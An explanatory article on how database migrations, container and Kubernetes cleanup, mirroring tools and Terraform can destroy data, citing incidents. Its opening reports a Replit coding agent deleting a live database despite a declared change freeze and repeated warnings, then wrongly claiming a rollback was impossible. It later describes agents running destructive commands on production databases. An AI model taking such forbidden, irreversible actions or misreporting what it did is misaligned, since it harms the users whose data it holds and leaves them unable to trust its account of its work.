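In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a website where an agent writes and runs the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

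LatestLY and TechIssuesToday both give the command as `npm run db:push`, taken from screenshots of the agent's explanation to Lemkin. Even a programmer can learn little from that text, because `npm`, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, runs whatever the project's settings define as `db:push`. The command most likely ran `drizzle-kit push`, since Replit's documentation names drizzle-kit as the tool that updates databases when a user publishes an application.

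The database was live because the project had only one, which the preview and the live application shared. Lemkin had assumed that the preview used separate data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed this account in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called it unacceptable. The Stack doubts that a nine-day-old application should be called "production".

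Masad's statement confirms the deletion, but the only evidence of which command caused it is the agent's own account. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had seen an empty database and assumed a push would be safe. If its queries did return nothing before the push, either it had queried the wrong place or some of the data was already gone. Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which. He later told Fortune that he would no longer take the agent's word that it had deleted a database.

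The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible, and some early reports repeated this as fact. In Replit, a rollback returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, and The Stack points out that the company's introductory guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Lemkin got the data back, but accounts differ on how. Fortune reports that he recovered it manually, while TechIssuesToday reports that the rollback function worked. Fast Company, as quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that Replit recovered it.

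Replit then began giving each application separate development and production databases, which protects live data from a push during development. But when a user publishes, Replit applies the structural changes made in development to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent renames a column in development by dropping it and adding another, the next publication deletes the customers' data in that column.

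### A production database in the shadow's place

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a developer lost the contents of a personal website to a command whose name suggests that it only compares things. The site's data was in Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model running in Claude Code, directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. The developer wrote on Reddit that the wipe came within ten minutes.

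The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema and prints the difference, and supplied the production database's address with the option `--shadow-database-url`. When one version is a folder of old migrations, Prisma runs them all in a spare database, called the shadow database, to find out what structure they add up to. It empties that database first so that nothing left over affects the result. On a developer's own machine, Prisma usually creates the shadow database and deletes it afterwards. Hosting services often don't permit this, so the user supplies an address with `--shadow-database-url`.

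Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases, but the command empties the shadow database without a confirmation prompt. According to Antipov (2026), who retells the developer's post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the command wiped all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 configurations for its comparison pages, along with its users, reviews and likes. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated migrations folder that had never included `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so those two tables disappeared altogether.

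Because of those two missing tables, this explanation is much better supported than the one for Replit. A plain deletion would have emptied or removed all 22 tables, whereas replaying outdated migrations leaves only the tables that existed when somebody last updated the folder.

The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer restored or rebuilt most of the content from backups and copies elsewhere, but the site needed a good deal of unplanned work.

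Antipov repeats the usual advice, including confirming dangerous commands by hand and previewing changes before making them. Neither would obviously have helped. `prisma migrate diff` itself previews changes, and a person asked to approve it would have had to know what a shadow database is and recognise the address. Either a read-only database account or an empty second database would have prevented the loss. With a read-only account, PostgreSQL would have rejected any command to drop the tables.

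The developer wrote that weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping anything. That is poor evidence that Opus 5 is more careless, since those models may never have needed to run a command that uses a shadow database.

### How far Prisma 8 closes the gap

Two days after the loss, Madden's post presented Prisma 8 as the remedy. Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database, and it plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema without connecting to any database. Its `db update` command replaces the old push. If a change would destroy data, the command prompts for confirmation, or, in an unattended run, stops and lists the destructive operations. The `-y` option accepts the listed operations, whereas the old `--accept-data-loss` accepted any data loss.

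Removing the shadow database does make the Supabase accident impossible in that form. The other claims are the vendor's own, and some go too far. An agent that used to add `--force` after an error can add `-y` just as easily. Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and a migration runs only if that version is the one it expects. This catches a wrong connection string, as Madden writes, but only if the two databases are at different versions. Just after a release, the development and production databases normally have the same schema, so a migration meant for one would also run on the other and delete any column it was written to drop.

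Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production password from opening its own connection and running any SQL. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations on the user's behalf, so that an agent never needs the password. Other credentials can be just as dangerous. Futurism reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the storage volume that held the data without using any SQL.

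## Container and Kubernetes cleanup that removes stored data

A database keeps its tables in ordinary files, and foreign keys and transactions don't protect those files from deletion. On many servers the files belong to a container, and commands that clean up containers can delete them.

### Containers, images and volumes

A container is a program running with its own file system, largely separated from the rest of the machine. It starts from an image, a read-only package containing the program and everything it needs to run. Docker is the best-known tool for building images and running containers.

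Deleting a container also deletes the changes it made to its own files, as Docker's *Persisting container data* explains. Programmers therefore treat containers as disposable, and they upgrade or repair a program by deleting its container and starting another.

Data that has to last goes into a volume, which Docker stores outside the container. Users choose the names of named volumes, such as `postgres_data`, while anonymous volumes get long random names. According to Docker, both kinds remain after the container is removed, except that if the container was started with `--rm`, its anonymous volumes are deleted with it.

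People often have anonymous volumes without knowing it. An image can declare that a folder belongs in a volume, as the official PostgreSQL image does, and Docker creates an anonymous volume for that folder if the user doesn't supply one. The command in Docker's guide starts a database with `-v postgres_data:/var/lib/postgresql` and the image `postgres:18`. If a user changes `18` to `17`, the command still works, but the older image keeps its data one folder deeper and declares a volume there. The user's tables end up in an anonymous volume, while `postgres_data` stays practically empty.

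### What each Docker command removes

Docker Compose runs several containers as one project, described in a Compose file. Ana's shop has one container for the website and one for the database.

| Command | Containers | Anonymous volumes | Named volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docker compose down` | the project's | none | none |
| `docker compose down -v` | the project's | those attached to its containers | those declared in the Compose file, unless marked external |
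| `docker system prune` | all stopped ones | none | none |
| `docker system prune --volumes` | all stopped ones | all unused ones | none |
| `docker volume prune` | none | all unused ones | none |
| `docker volume prune -a` | none | all unused ones | all unused ones |

The `prune` commands cover every project on the machine and ask for confirmation unless the user adds `-f`. `docker compose down` is limited to one project, but it doesn't ask, even with `-v`, which also removes volumes. The opening line of its reference page lists "containers, networks, volumes, and images" as what the command removes. The explanation that it removes only containers and networks by default appears further down, so a reader who stops at the first line could conclude that `-v` adds nothing.

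Docker treats a volume as unused when no container refers to it. A stopped container still counts, but a deleted one doesn't. Suppose Ana runs `docker compose down` on Friday, which deletes her database's container but keeps its named volume. On Saturday a coding agent runs out of disk space and runs `docker volume prune -af`. Docker deletes the volume, and the database with it, because no container refers to it anymore. The same command would have kept the volume on Friday morning, when the container still existed.

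`docker system prune --volumes` removes stopped containers first and then unused anonymous volumes. If a stopped database kept its tables in an anonymous volume, that volume is still in use when the prompt appears, but becomes unused once the command removes the container, so it is deleted too. The prompt lists stopped containers and unused anonymous volumes, but doesn't mention that removing the containers can make more volumes unused. Docker's sample output lists the deleted volumes by random 64-character names, followed by the amount of space reclaimed.

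`docker compose down` leaves anonymous volumes in place, but the next `docker compose up` doesn't reattach them because they have no stable name. A database that keeps its data in an anonymous volume therefore starts empty, although the old data is still on the disk. Someone who then cleans up by removing unused volumes may destroy the only copy.

By default, Compose names a project after its folder, so copies of the shop in `/home/ana/shop` and `/tmp/shop` count as the same project. Running `docker compose down -v` in `/tmp/shop` therefore deletes the database of the real shop in `/home/ana/shop`. The `DOCKER_HOST` variable can also direct every Docker command to another machine.

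### The change of default in Docker 23

Morley explains in *Update docs/command output for volume pruning* that `docker volume prune` and `docker system prune --volumes` removed all unused volumes, including named ones, before version 1.42 of Docker's API (the set of requests its programs exchange). Docker (2023) narrowed the default in release 23.0.0, on 1 February, and added the `-a` option in April to restore the old behavior. In between, users who wanted that behavior had to write `--filter all=1`.

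Typing `docker` starts a client, which sends requests to a background program called the daemon. The new, safer default applies only when both support API 1.42, according to Mirantis' *23.0.1* (2023), the release notes for a commercial edition of Docker. An old client can therefore delete named volumes even when the daemon is new. So can a current client if the variable `DOCKER_API_VERSION` sets it to an earlier API version.

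Old clients have stayed in use longer than one might expect. Docker 29.0, released in November 2025, stopped accepting clients that use an API version below 1.44. GitLab's *Investigate and fix Docker 29 API compatibility issues* lists the resulting failures in its software for running automated jobs, where several components had assumed version 1.41. One failure was in a script that clears Docker's cache. According to Docker's *release notes* (2026), release 29.3.0 lowered the minimum to 1.40 in March, so clients from before the change to pruning can connect again. It is unclear whether the daemon still applies the old rule to their prune requests, but it is safer to assume it does.

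Docker's documentation is inconsistent about which volumes `docker volume prune` removes. The guide to persisting data still describes it as removing all unused volumes, while the reference page limits it to anonymous ones. The guide's description is outdated but errs towards caution. Plain `docker volume prune` can still destroy data, because old installations also remove unused named volumes, and any installation will remove a database stored in an unused anonymous volume.

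### One Kubernetes namespace, step by step

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Users describe what they want as objects, and background programs called controllers create or delete things until the cluster matches that description. A pod is an object that represents one or more containers running together. A namespace is a named group of objects, often one per team or application. `kubectl` is the usual command-line program for managing a cluster.

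Kubernetes storage has three linked parts. A persistent volume claim is a request for storage, such as "100 GB for the database", and belongs to a namespace. A persistent volume, which belongs to no namespace, is the cluster's record of the storage that satisfies the claim. The storage itself is usually a disk rented from a cloud provider.

Suppose Ana runs `kubectl delete namespace shop-test`, and the namespace contains a database.

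1. Kubernetes marks the namespace for deletion, without asking for confirmation. `kubectl` prints `namespace "shop-test" deleted`, although the contents are still there.
2. A controller deletes every object in the namespace, including the pods, the stored passwords and the claim.
3. The claim remains until the database's pod has stopped, because Kubernetes protects claims that are in use. This only delays the deletion.
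4. Once the claim is gone, Kubernetes marks the persistent volume as released and looks at its reclaim policy.
5. If the policy is `Delete`, a storage driver tells the cloud provider to delete the disk, and Kubernetes removes the persistent volume. If the policy is `Retain`, both stay.

Ana's command doesn't mention the claim or the disk, and even a server-side dry run would report only the namespace. Despite its name, `kubectl get all -n shop-test` would also leave out claims and stored passwords if she ran it first to check the contents. `kubectl get pvc -n shop-test` lists the claims, and `kubectl get pv` shows each volume's reclaim policy.

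Most volumes have the reclaim policy `Delete`. For each new storage claim, Kubernetes normally creates a disk using a template called a storage class. The new volume inherits the template's reclaim policy, which is `Delete` unless an administrator chose otherwise. This default prevents short-lived tests from leaving behind disks that the company has to pay for. When an administrator creates a persistent volume by hand for an existing disk, the default is `Retain`, since the disk may have been in use before Kubernetes managed it.

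The default `Delete` policy suits test databases, but production databases usually get their disks the same way. An administrator can switch an existing volume to `Retain` by editing it. A new storage class with that policy affects only volumes later created from it. Even after the claim is marked for deletion, switching the volume to `Retain` saves the disk if the database's pod is still running.

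`Retain` keeps the data but doesn't reconnect it to a new installation. The old volume is still tied to the deleted claim, so if Ana reinstalls the shop, her new claim gets a new, empty disk. To recover the data, she has to clear the old link by hand and point a claim at the retained volume. If the namespace also held an encryption key, she needs another copy of it.

None of this protects against choosing the wrong cluster. `kubectl` reads the current cluster and login from a settings file, and a coding agent running as Ana uses the same file. If she last worked on production, `kubectl delete namespace shop` deletes the `shop` namespace in production, even if the agent's task only involved a test cluster.

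### Owners and dependents

Objects in Kubernetes can have owners. A Deployment, which keeps a chosen number of identical pods running, owns a ReplicaSet, which owns the pods. When someone deletes the Deployment, a controller called the garbage collector deletes the objects that list it as their owner, then the objects that those own, and so on. Only the dependent object stores the link, as in a database cascade. The option `--cascade=orphan` deletes the owner and leaves the dependents running.

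The garbage collector also deletes objects whose owner no longer exists, which can undo a recovery. Suppose Ana restores her objects from saved text files after an accident. Each file still lists the object's owner by its old unique identifier, but a recreated owner has a new one. Kubernetes accepts the restored objects, and the garbage collector then deletes them because the owner they list no longer exists.

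Databases on Kubernetes usually run in a StatefulSet, which gives each pod a fixed name and its own claim. Deleting a StatefulSet, or reducing its number of pods, leaves the claims and their disks in place by default. If `persistentVolumeClaimRetentionPolicy` is set to `Delete`, the claims are given an owner and the garbage collector deletes them. The reclaim policy also uses the values `Retain` and `Delete`, but it controls what happens to the disk after the claim is gone, while the retention policy controls whether the claim is deleted. Deleting the namespace deletes the claims regardless of the retention policy.

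### Removing a type and removing a package

Kubernetes lets users add new types of object through a custom resource definition. A cluster might have a type called `Database`, along with a program, known as an operator, that creates a StatefulSet and storage for each `Database` object. If twelve teams have created 30 databases in their own namespaces, this command deletes all 30 objects:

`kubectl delete crd databases.example.com`

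When you delete the CustomResourceDefinition for a type such as `Database`, Kubernetes first deletes every object of that type in every namespace, because it can't keep objects whose type no longer exists. If the operator made each `Database` object the owner of its PersistentVolumeClaims, the garbage collector deletes those claims too, and each volume's reclaim policy determines whether its disk is also deleted.

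Few people would type that command casually, but a more ordinary one can have the same effect. An operator's installation instructions are often just `kubectl apply -f operator.yaml`, and the obvious way to remove it is `kubectl delete -f operator.yaml`, which deletes everything the file describes. That usually includes the custom resource definition, so someone who only wanted to reinstall a faulty operator loses the databases it managed.

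Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, avoids this accident in some cases. `helm uninstall shop` does not ask for confirmation before deleting the objects that the package installed. It leaves custom resource definitions from the package's `crds` folder in place, but deletes any stored among the package's ordinary templates.

Whether stored data survives `helm uninstall` also depends on the package. If the package defines a PersistentVolumeClaim as a separate object, the command deletes the claim and, under the usual reclaim policy, the disk as well. If a StatefulSet in the package creates the claims, they survive. Two packages for the same database can therefore behave differently, but Helm prints the same message for both, `release "shop" uninstalled`. A package can protect an individual claim with the annotation `helm.sh/resource-policy: keep`.

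### What removing a finalizer skips

A finalizer is an entry on a Kubernetes object that delays its deletion. When someone deletes the object, Kubernetes first marks it for deletion. A controller then cleans up and removes its finalizer, and Kubernetes removes the object once no finalizers are left. Kubernetes uses a finalizer to protect persistent volume claims that are in use.

If the responsible controller is no longer running, the object stays in `Terminating` indefinitely. Deleting `operator.yaml` can cause this, because the operator may stop before it has cleaned up its databases. A namespace containing such an object gets stuck as well. People online often recommend emptying the finalizer list by hand, which works at once because Kubernetes no longer waits for the clean-up.

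| Finalizer on | What it waits for | What can happen if someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | pods to stop using the storage | with the policy `Delete`, the disk goes as soon as the running database lets go of it |
| A persistent volume | the driver to delete the disk | the disk remains, with a monthly bill and no record in Kubernetes |
| A namespace | deletion of its contents | leftover objects stay hidden, and reappear if someone creates a namespace of the same name |
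| A `Database` object | the operator's own steps, perhaps a last backup | the backup never happens |

When a production claim is stuck in `Terminating`, its finalizer is the only thing keeping it in existence. Someone who mistakes the finalizer for the fault and removes it completes the deletion, because Kubernetes cannot cancel a deletion once it has marked the object. Switching the volume to `Retain` should come before removing the finalizer.

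### Skyscanner's outage in 2021

Controllers can also delete resources without anyone typing a delete command. On 25 August 2021, the travel search company Skyscanner was offline worldwide for more than four hours. In a public incident report, its engineers traced the outage to a change of a few characters in a configuration template. Skyscanner used Argo CD, a program that keeps clusters matched to configuration stored in git. After the change, Argo CD no longer found valid configuration for the company's services and deleted all 478.

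Skyscanner ran its services in several regions so that a failure in one would not take down the site, but the template applied to every region. The configuration was still in git, so the engineers could correct the template and redeploy the services.

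## Mirroring commands that delete at the destination

Argo CD deleted Skyscanner's services because it no longer found them in the configuration it was meant to match. Mirroring commands do the same with files. They make a destination match a source by copying what the destination lacks, replacing what differs and deleting what exists only at the destination.

People mostly use mirroring commands to make backups. If Ana backs up her documents with an ordinary copying command, the backup keeps an old copy of every file she later deletes or renames, and after a few years it is full of them. A mirroring command deletes these old copies.

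### Five mirroring commands

`rsync` copies files between folders or machines, and `rclone` does the same with cloud storage services. `aws s3 sync` copies files to and from Amazon's S3 storage service, which keeps them in named containers called buckets. `robocopy` is a file-copying tool that comes with Windows. `git push --mirror` mirrors a repository's branches and tags.

| Command | When it deletes | Replaces a newer copy at the destination | Limit on deletions |
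|---|---|---|---|
| `rsync -a` | with `--delete` | yes, unless `--update` | `--max-delete` |
| `rclone sync` | always | yes, unless `--update` | `--max-delete`, `--max-delete-size` |
| `aws s3 sync` | with `--delete` | usually | none |
| `robocopy` | with `/MIR` or `/PURGE` | yes, unless `/XO` | none |
| `git push` | with `--mirror` or `--prune` | yes, with `--mirror` | none |

Commands named "sync" differ in whether they delete files at the destination. `aws s3 sync` only adds and replaces files unless the user requests deletion, while `rclone sync` always deletes destination files that are missing from the source. Rclone's documentation recommends `rclone copy` for users who don't want this. Dropbox and similar programs use "sync" to mean carrying changes in both directions, which none of these five commands does.

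### Files that were never in the source

Microsoft defines robocopy's `/mir` option as `/e`, which copies subfolders, plus `/purge`, which deletes destination files and folders that "no longer exist in the source". Despite the words "no longer", this includes files that somebody created at the destination and that were never in the source. Robocopy keeps no record of earlier runs and compares the two places only as they are now.

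Microsoft's *If you ask robocopy to destroy the destination* describes a customer who lost a folder this way. The customer created `spreadsheets` inside `D:\backups\fdrive`, copied two files into it from the `F:` drive, and then decided to back up the whole drive:

`robocopy /MIR F: D:\backups\fdrive`

The command eventually hit "Access denied" errors. The customer stopped it and found that `spreadsheets` was gone, presumably because `F:` had no matching folder. The two files had come from `F:`, so the originals may well have survived. The customer thought robocopy should have asked for confirmation, since the destination wasn't empty. Microsoft's blogger replied that deleting is what `/MIR` means. A prompt would also quickly lose its value, because a mirror's destination is normally empty only the first time.

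Git's manual has a similar ambiguity. According to the edition that Arch Linux publishes, `--mirror` removes "deleted refs" from the remote. A ref is a name, such as a branch or tag, that points to a commit. In practice, git removes every ref that the local repository lacks. Suppose the remote has twelve branches and Ana, who has only ever had `main` locally, runs `git push --mirror`. Git deletes the other eleven. A patch proposed on the Git mailing list would document this behavior in the manual. Hamano and Whitcroft introduced the option in *Teach send-pack a mirror mode* for backing up to another repository, which would not normally contain anyone else's branches.

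A plain `git push` can also mirror. If Ana makes a backup with `git clone --mirror`, git turns mirroring on in that copy's settings. If she ran `git push` there two months later, git would delete every branch created on the server since the backup and return the rest to their positions at that time. Gerrit reset branches in the Jenkins repositories in much the same way.

### The backup mirrored onto the laptop

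Ana's laptop has 1,000 documents in one folder. Since her last backup she has created 50 of them, edited 30 and deleted none. The backup therefore holds 950 files, of which 920 match the laptop and 30 are older versions. These two commands differ only in the order of the folders:

```
rsync -a --delete /home/ana/documents/ /mnt/backup/documents/
rsync -a --delete /mnt/backup/documents/ /home/ana/documents/
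```

| | Laptop to backup | Backup to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 new files | copied to the backup | deleted from the laptop |
| 30 edited files | new versions replace old ones | old versions replace new ones |
| 920 unchanged files | left alone | left alone |
| Files in each place afterwards | 1,000 | 950 |
| Output and exit status | nothing, zero | nothing, zero |

The second command destroys everything Ana has done since the backup. The `-a` option preserves modification times, so even the 30 files rsync has just replaced have their old dates. If Ana then runs the first command, as she had meant to, it changes nothing, because the two folders are already identical.

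By default, rsync overwrites the 30 edited files even though the laptop's versions are newer. Its manual page, *rsync(1)* (2024), describes a "quick check" that looks for any difference in size or modification time. If there is one, rsync copies the source's version, whether or not it is newer. Someone restoring a backup needs this behavior, because a file that a program has just garbled is newer than its backup.

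With `--update`, rsync skips files that are newer at the destination, which would have saved the 30 edited files. It would still have deleted the 50 new ones, because `--update` is what the manual calls a transfer rule, which affects which files rsync copies but not which it deletes.

`aws s3 sync` copies a file whenever the source and destination sizes differ, even if the destination copy is newer. When downloading, it also replaces a local file of the same size if the local file is newer. A user who corrects one digit in a local file could therefore lose the correction at the next download.

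### A job that mirrored both ways

Kong, in *aws s3 sync delete removed new files in local*, gives a first-hand account of a reversed mirror on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Kong had files on a server and in a bucket. New files uploaded to the server were supposed to reach the bucket, and files deleted from the bucket were supposed to disappear from the server. A scheduled job ran these two commands:

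```
aws s3 sync s3://my-bucket/ ./ --delete
aws s3 sync ./ s3://my-bucket/ --delete
```

The bucket held `1.jpg`, and Kong uploaded `2.jpg` to the server. Because `2.jpg` was not in the bucket, the first command deleted it from the server, so the second command had nothing new to upload.

Swapping the two lines would protect new uploads but undo deletions made in the bucket. If Kong deleted `1.jpg` there, the job would upload it again from the server. When a file exists in only one of two places, you can't tell from their current contents whether somebody added it there or deleted it from the other. A program that syncs in both directions has to remember what existed after its last run. Rclone has a separate command for this, `bisync`.

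### Sources with missing files

If the external disk with Ana's photographs fails to mount (attach) at `/mnt/photos`, that path is an empty folder on her server's own disk. The command `rsync -a --delete /mnt/photos/ /backup/photos/` then reads the empty folder without error and deletes every photograph in the backup.

If `/mnt/photos` didn't exist, rsync would report an error and delete nothing. Ana can get the same protection by keeping her photographs in a folder on the external disk and using `/mnt/photos/library/` as the source, because that path doesn't exist when the disk isn't mounted.

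S3 has no real folders, only files whose names begin with the same text, such as `photos/`. So if Ana misspells the source as `s3://ana-backup/phtoos/`, S3 returns an empty list instead of an error, and `--delete` empties the destination folder.

Replacing a source folder with a symbolic link can delete the folder's backup. Suppose Ana moves `photos/2024` to a larger disk and leaves a symbolic link in its place so that her programs still find the pictures. When she next runs rsync, `-a` makes it copy the link as a link, and `--delete` allows it to remove the real `2024` folder from the backup and put the link there instead. The backup then has a link in place of the 2024 photos, and the only remaining copy is on the larger disk.

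Normally, `--exclude='*.mov'` stops rsync from copying `.mov` files to the backup or deleting those already there. Adding `--delete-excluded` makes rsync delete them from the backup, even if they are still in the source.

Like rsync, rclone has a `--delete-excluded` option, but rclone's filters include limits on age and size. Someone who runs `rclone sync --max-age 7d --delete-excluded` to save time by copying only the past week's files would delete everything older from the backup. Rclone's documentation warns of the same effect with `--max-depth`, which limits how many levels of folders the command looks through, because files below the limit count as excluded. In rsync, `--max-size` only limits which files are transferred, so it doesn't expose large files to deletion.

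### One slash

Ana's `/backup` folder contains `photos`, `invoices` and `letters`. She can update the photographs with the first of these commands, but not with the second:

```
rsync -a --delete /home/ana/photos /backup/
rsync -a --delete /home/ana/photos/ /backup/
```

Without a slash after the source, rsync copies the folder itself and deletes only inside `/backup/photos`. If the slash is there, rsync copies the folder's contents and makes `/backup` match them, deleting `invoices`, `letters` and the old `photos` folder, then putting the photographs directly into `/backup`. Bash adds this slash when someone completes a folder's name with the Tab key.

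The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If Ana leaves out the slash and gives `/backup/photos/` as the destination, she gets a second copy in `/backup/photos/photos`, and the first copy is unchanged.

`rclone sync`, `aws s3 sync` and robocopy always mirror the contents of the source directory, with or without a trailing slash. Replacing `rsync -a --delete` with `rclone sync` in Ana's safe command would therefore delete her invoices and letters.

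### Errors repeated on a schedule

Ana's mirror job runs at two every morning. If a coding agent deletes her documents at three in the afternoon, she has eleven hours to notice before the job deletes them from the backup too. The mirror protects her well against a broken disk, but unless she also keeps older copies, it protects her from deletions and bad edits only until the next run.

She has no such interval when the disk is unmounted, because the scheduled job itself does the damage. On Linux the usual scheduler, cron, sends an email only if a job prints something, and this one prints nothing, so she may not find out until she needs a photograph.

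### What the built-in limits catch

The table shows how rsync's options affect two of the accidents above. In the empty-source example, the backup holds 1,000 files in one folder.

| Option added to `rsync -a --delete` | 50 new files, direction reversed | 30 edited files, direction reversed | 1,000 files, source empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all deleted | all replaced | all deleted |
| `--update` | all deleted | all kept | all deleted |
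| `--max-delete=10` | 10 deleted | all replaced | 10 deleted |
| `--max-delete=100` | all deleted | all replaced | 100 deleted |
| `--backup-dir` | moved aside | new versions moved aside | moved aside |

By default, rsync stops deleting if it has trouble reading the source. According to *rsync(1)*, this prevents a temporary fault, such as one on a network disk, from causing mass deletion. This safeguard didn't affect the results in the table because both sources were readable. It can also take effect too late, because rsync normally deletes as it goes and may reach an unreadable folder after it has already deleted files from earlier ones. The `--delete-after` option postpones deletions until copying is finished, as rclone does by default.

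A folder that Ana has no permission to read also counts as a read error, so one such folder can stop a mirror from deleting anything for months. The `--ignore-errors` option lets the deletions resume, but it also removes the protection against real faults.

`--max-delete` limits the number of deletions in both rsync and rclone. Rsync deletes files up to the limit, then skips the remaining deletions, prints a warning and returns exit status 25. Rclone stops the whole operation with a fatal error. Neither limit counts replaced files. The right number is hard to choose, since a limit of 100 would have let Ana's reversed command delete all 50 new documents. Rclone's `--max-delete-size` limits the total size of deleted files instead, which helps when a few large files matter more than many small ones.

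In current versions of rsync, `--max-delete=0` reports what it would delete and deletes nothing. Before version 3.0.0 it meant no limit, and Macs came with version 2.6.9 for many years. `--max-delete=-1` forbids deletions in both old and new versions.

Of these options, only `--backup-dir` covers both deleted and replaced files. It moves them to another folder, from which Ana could recover all 80 documents. According to Rclone's documentation, a later run can overwrite what an earlier one saved if both use the same folder, and putting the date in the folder's name helps prevent this. A job that runs more than once a day needs the time in the name as well.

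## Cloud commands and infrastructure teardown

Tools that manage cloud infrastructure compare a written configuration, a record of what they did earlier, and the infrastructure that actually exists. If the record is missing or wrong, the tool can delete a company's database even when it follows the configuration exactly.

Companies rent servers, databases and storage from cloud providers, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Each rented item is called a resource. Programmers can create resources one by one on the provider's website, called the console, but for larger systems they usually describe the resources in text files and let a tool create them. The best-known tool of this kind is HashiCorp's Terraform, and AWS has its own, CloudFormation.

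### Configuration, state file and real resources

Part of the configuration for Ana's shop describes its database:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  identifier        = "shop-production"
  engine            = "postgres"
  storage_encrypted = false
}
```

When Terraform creates this database, it adds an entry to its state file that links the name `aws_db_instance.shop` to the real database. On later runs, Terraform reads the state file, requests the current settings of every resource listed there, and compares them with the configuration. `terraform plan` prints the changes needed to make the resources match the configuration. `terraform apply` prints the same list, asks for confirmation, and makes the changes.

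| In the configuration | In the state file | Exists in the cloud | What `terraform apply` does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes, with the same settings | nothing |
| yes | yes | yes, with a different setting | changes or replaces it |
| yes | yes | no | creates it again |
| yes | no | yes | tries to create a second one |
| no | yes | yes | deletes it |
| no | no | yes | nothing |

Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources missing from its state file. If the file is lost, the infrastructure it tracked keeps running, but Terraform treats all of it as not yet built.

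By default, Terraform keeps its state file in the project folder as `terraform.tfstate`. The file can contain passwords, so programmers usually keep it out of git. A fresh clone therefore has the configuration but no state file, and running `git clean -fdx` in the original folder deletes an ignored state file. Teams normally store the file somewhere shared instead, such as an S3 bucket.

### One edited line, one empty database

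Suppose Ana changes `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`, a sensible security measure. AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform plans to replace it:

```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform normally deletes the old database before creating the new one. The new database has the right name and settings but no customers or orders, because Terraform manages the database server and not the rows in it. To keep her data, Ana would have to take a snapshot (a saved copy of the whole database), make an encrypted copy of the snapshot, and restore the database from the encrypted copy.

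Nothing in the configuration marks some settings as more dangerous than others. The information comes from the provider, a plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular cloud. According to a copy of Terraform's documentation on Mintlify, the provider's reply during planning lists which changed settings require a replacement. For Ana's database, five small edits have quite different effects:

| Edit | Effect |
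|---|---|
| Raise the storage from 20 to 50 gigabytes | changes the existing database |
| Turn on encryption | replaces it |
| Change the administrator's user name | replaces it |
| Rename the block from `shop` to `main` | deletes one database and creates another |
| Remove the block | deletes the database |

Terraform treats the rename as a removal and an addition, as some migration tools do with a renamed column. A `moved` block in the configuration records that `shop` and `main` are the same resource.

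People can also request a replacement directly. HashiCorp gives the example of a server that has become slow. `terraform taint aws_instance.my_vm_1` marks the server, and the next `terraform apply` deletes it and creates another. The mark stays in the state file, so a colleague who later applies an unrelated edit may replace the server. HashiCorp now recommends the `-replace` option, which requests and performs the replacement in one command.

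In CloudFormation, a user can restore a database from a snapshot by adding the line `DBSnapshotIdentifier` to the template, which is CloudFormation's name for a configuration file. Later updates leave the data alone while that line stays the same. If someone removes it because it looks obsolete, the next update creates an empty database and deletes the original, according to AWS. Changing the line to a different snapshot also deletes the original, but AWS restores the new database from that snapshot.

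The template's `DeletionPolicy` can make CloudFormation keep a resource or take a snapshot before deleting it, but it doesn't protect Ana here. AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute* states that the policy doesn't apply to resources that CloudFormation replaces during an update. Those resources need a separate setting, `UpdateReplacePolicy`.

### What `terraform destroy` covers

`terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file, even though the user doesn't name any of them in the command. Removing a resource from the configuration doesn't protect it. If someone deletes a database's block but hasn't applied the change, the database is still in the state file, so `terraform destroy` deletes it.

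`terraform destroy` lists the resources it will destroy and waits for the user to type `yes`, unless the command includes `-auto-approve`. In current versions, `terraform apply -destroy` does the same thing. HashiCorp notes that in version 0.15 and earlier, only `terraform plan` accepted the `-destroy` option.

What the same command deletes in the same folder therefore depends on the state file. It deletes nothing if there is no state file, and if the file is old, it deletes the listed resources that still exist but misses any created later. If someone copies in another project's state file, the command deletes that project's resources, if Ana's login has access to them.

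Each Terraform state file contains an identifier and a serial number. Terraform's command for uploading a state file checks both, and normally won't replace a file with an older one or one from another project. Copying or unpacking a file into the folder bypasses this check.

### The DataTalks.Club course platform

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he lost the platform behind the courses, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is the fullest account.

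He was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He added the site to the course platform's existing Terraform project so the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev had recently changed computers. He thought his Terraform state file was in S3, but it was on the old machine. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was reading it. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates of the production resources.

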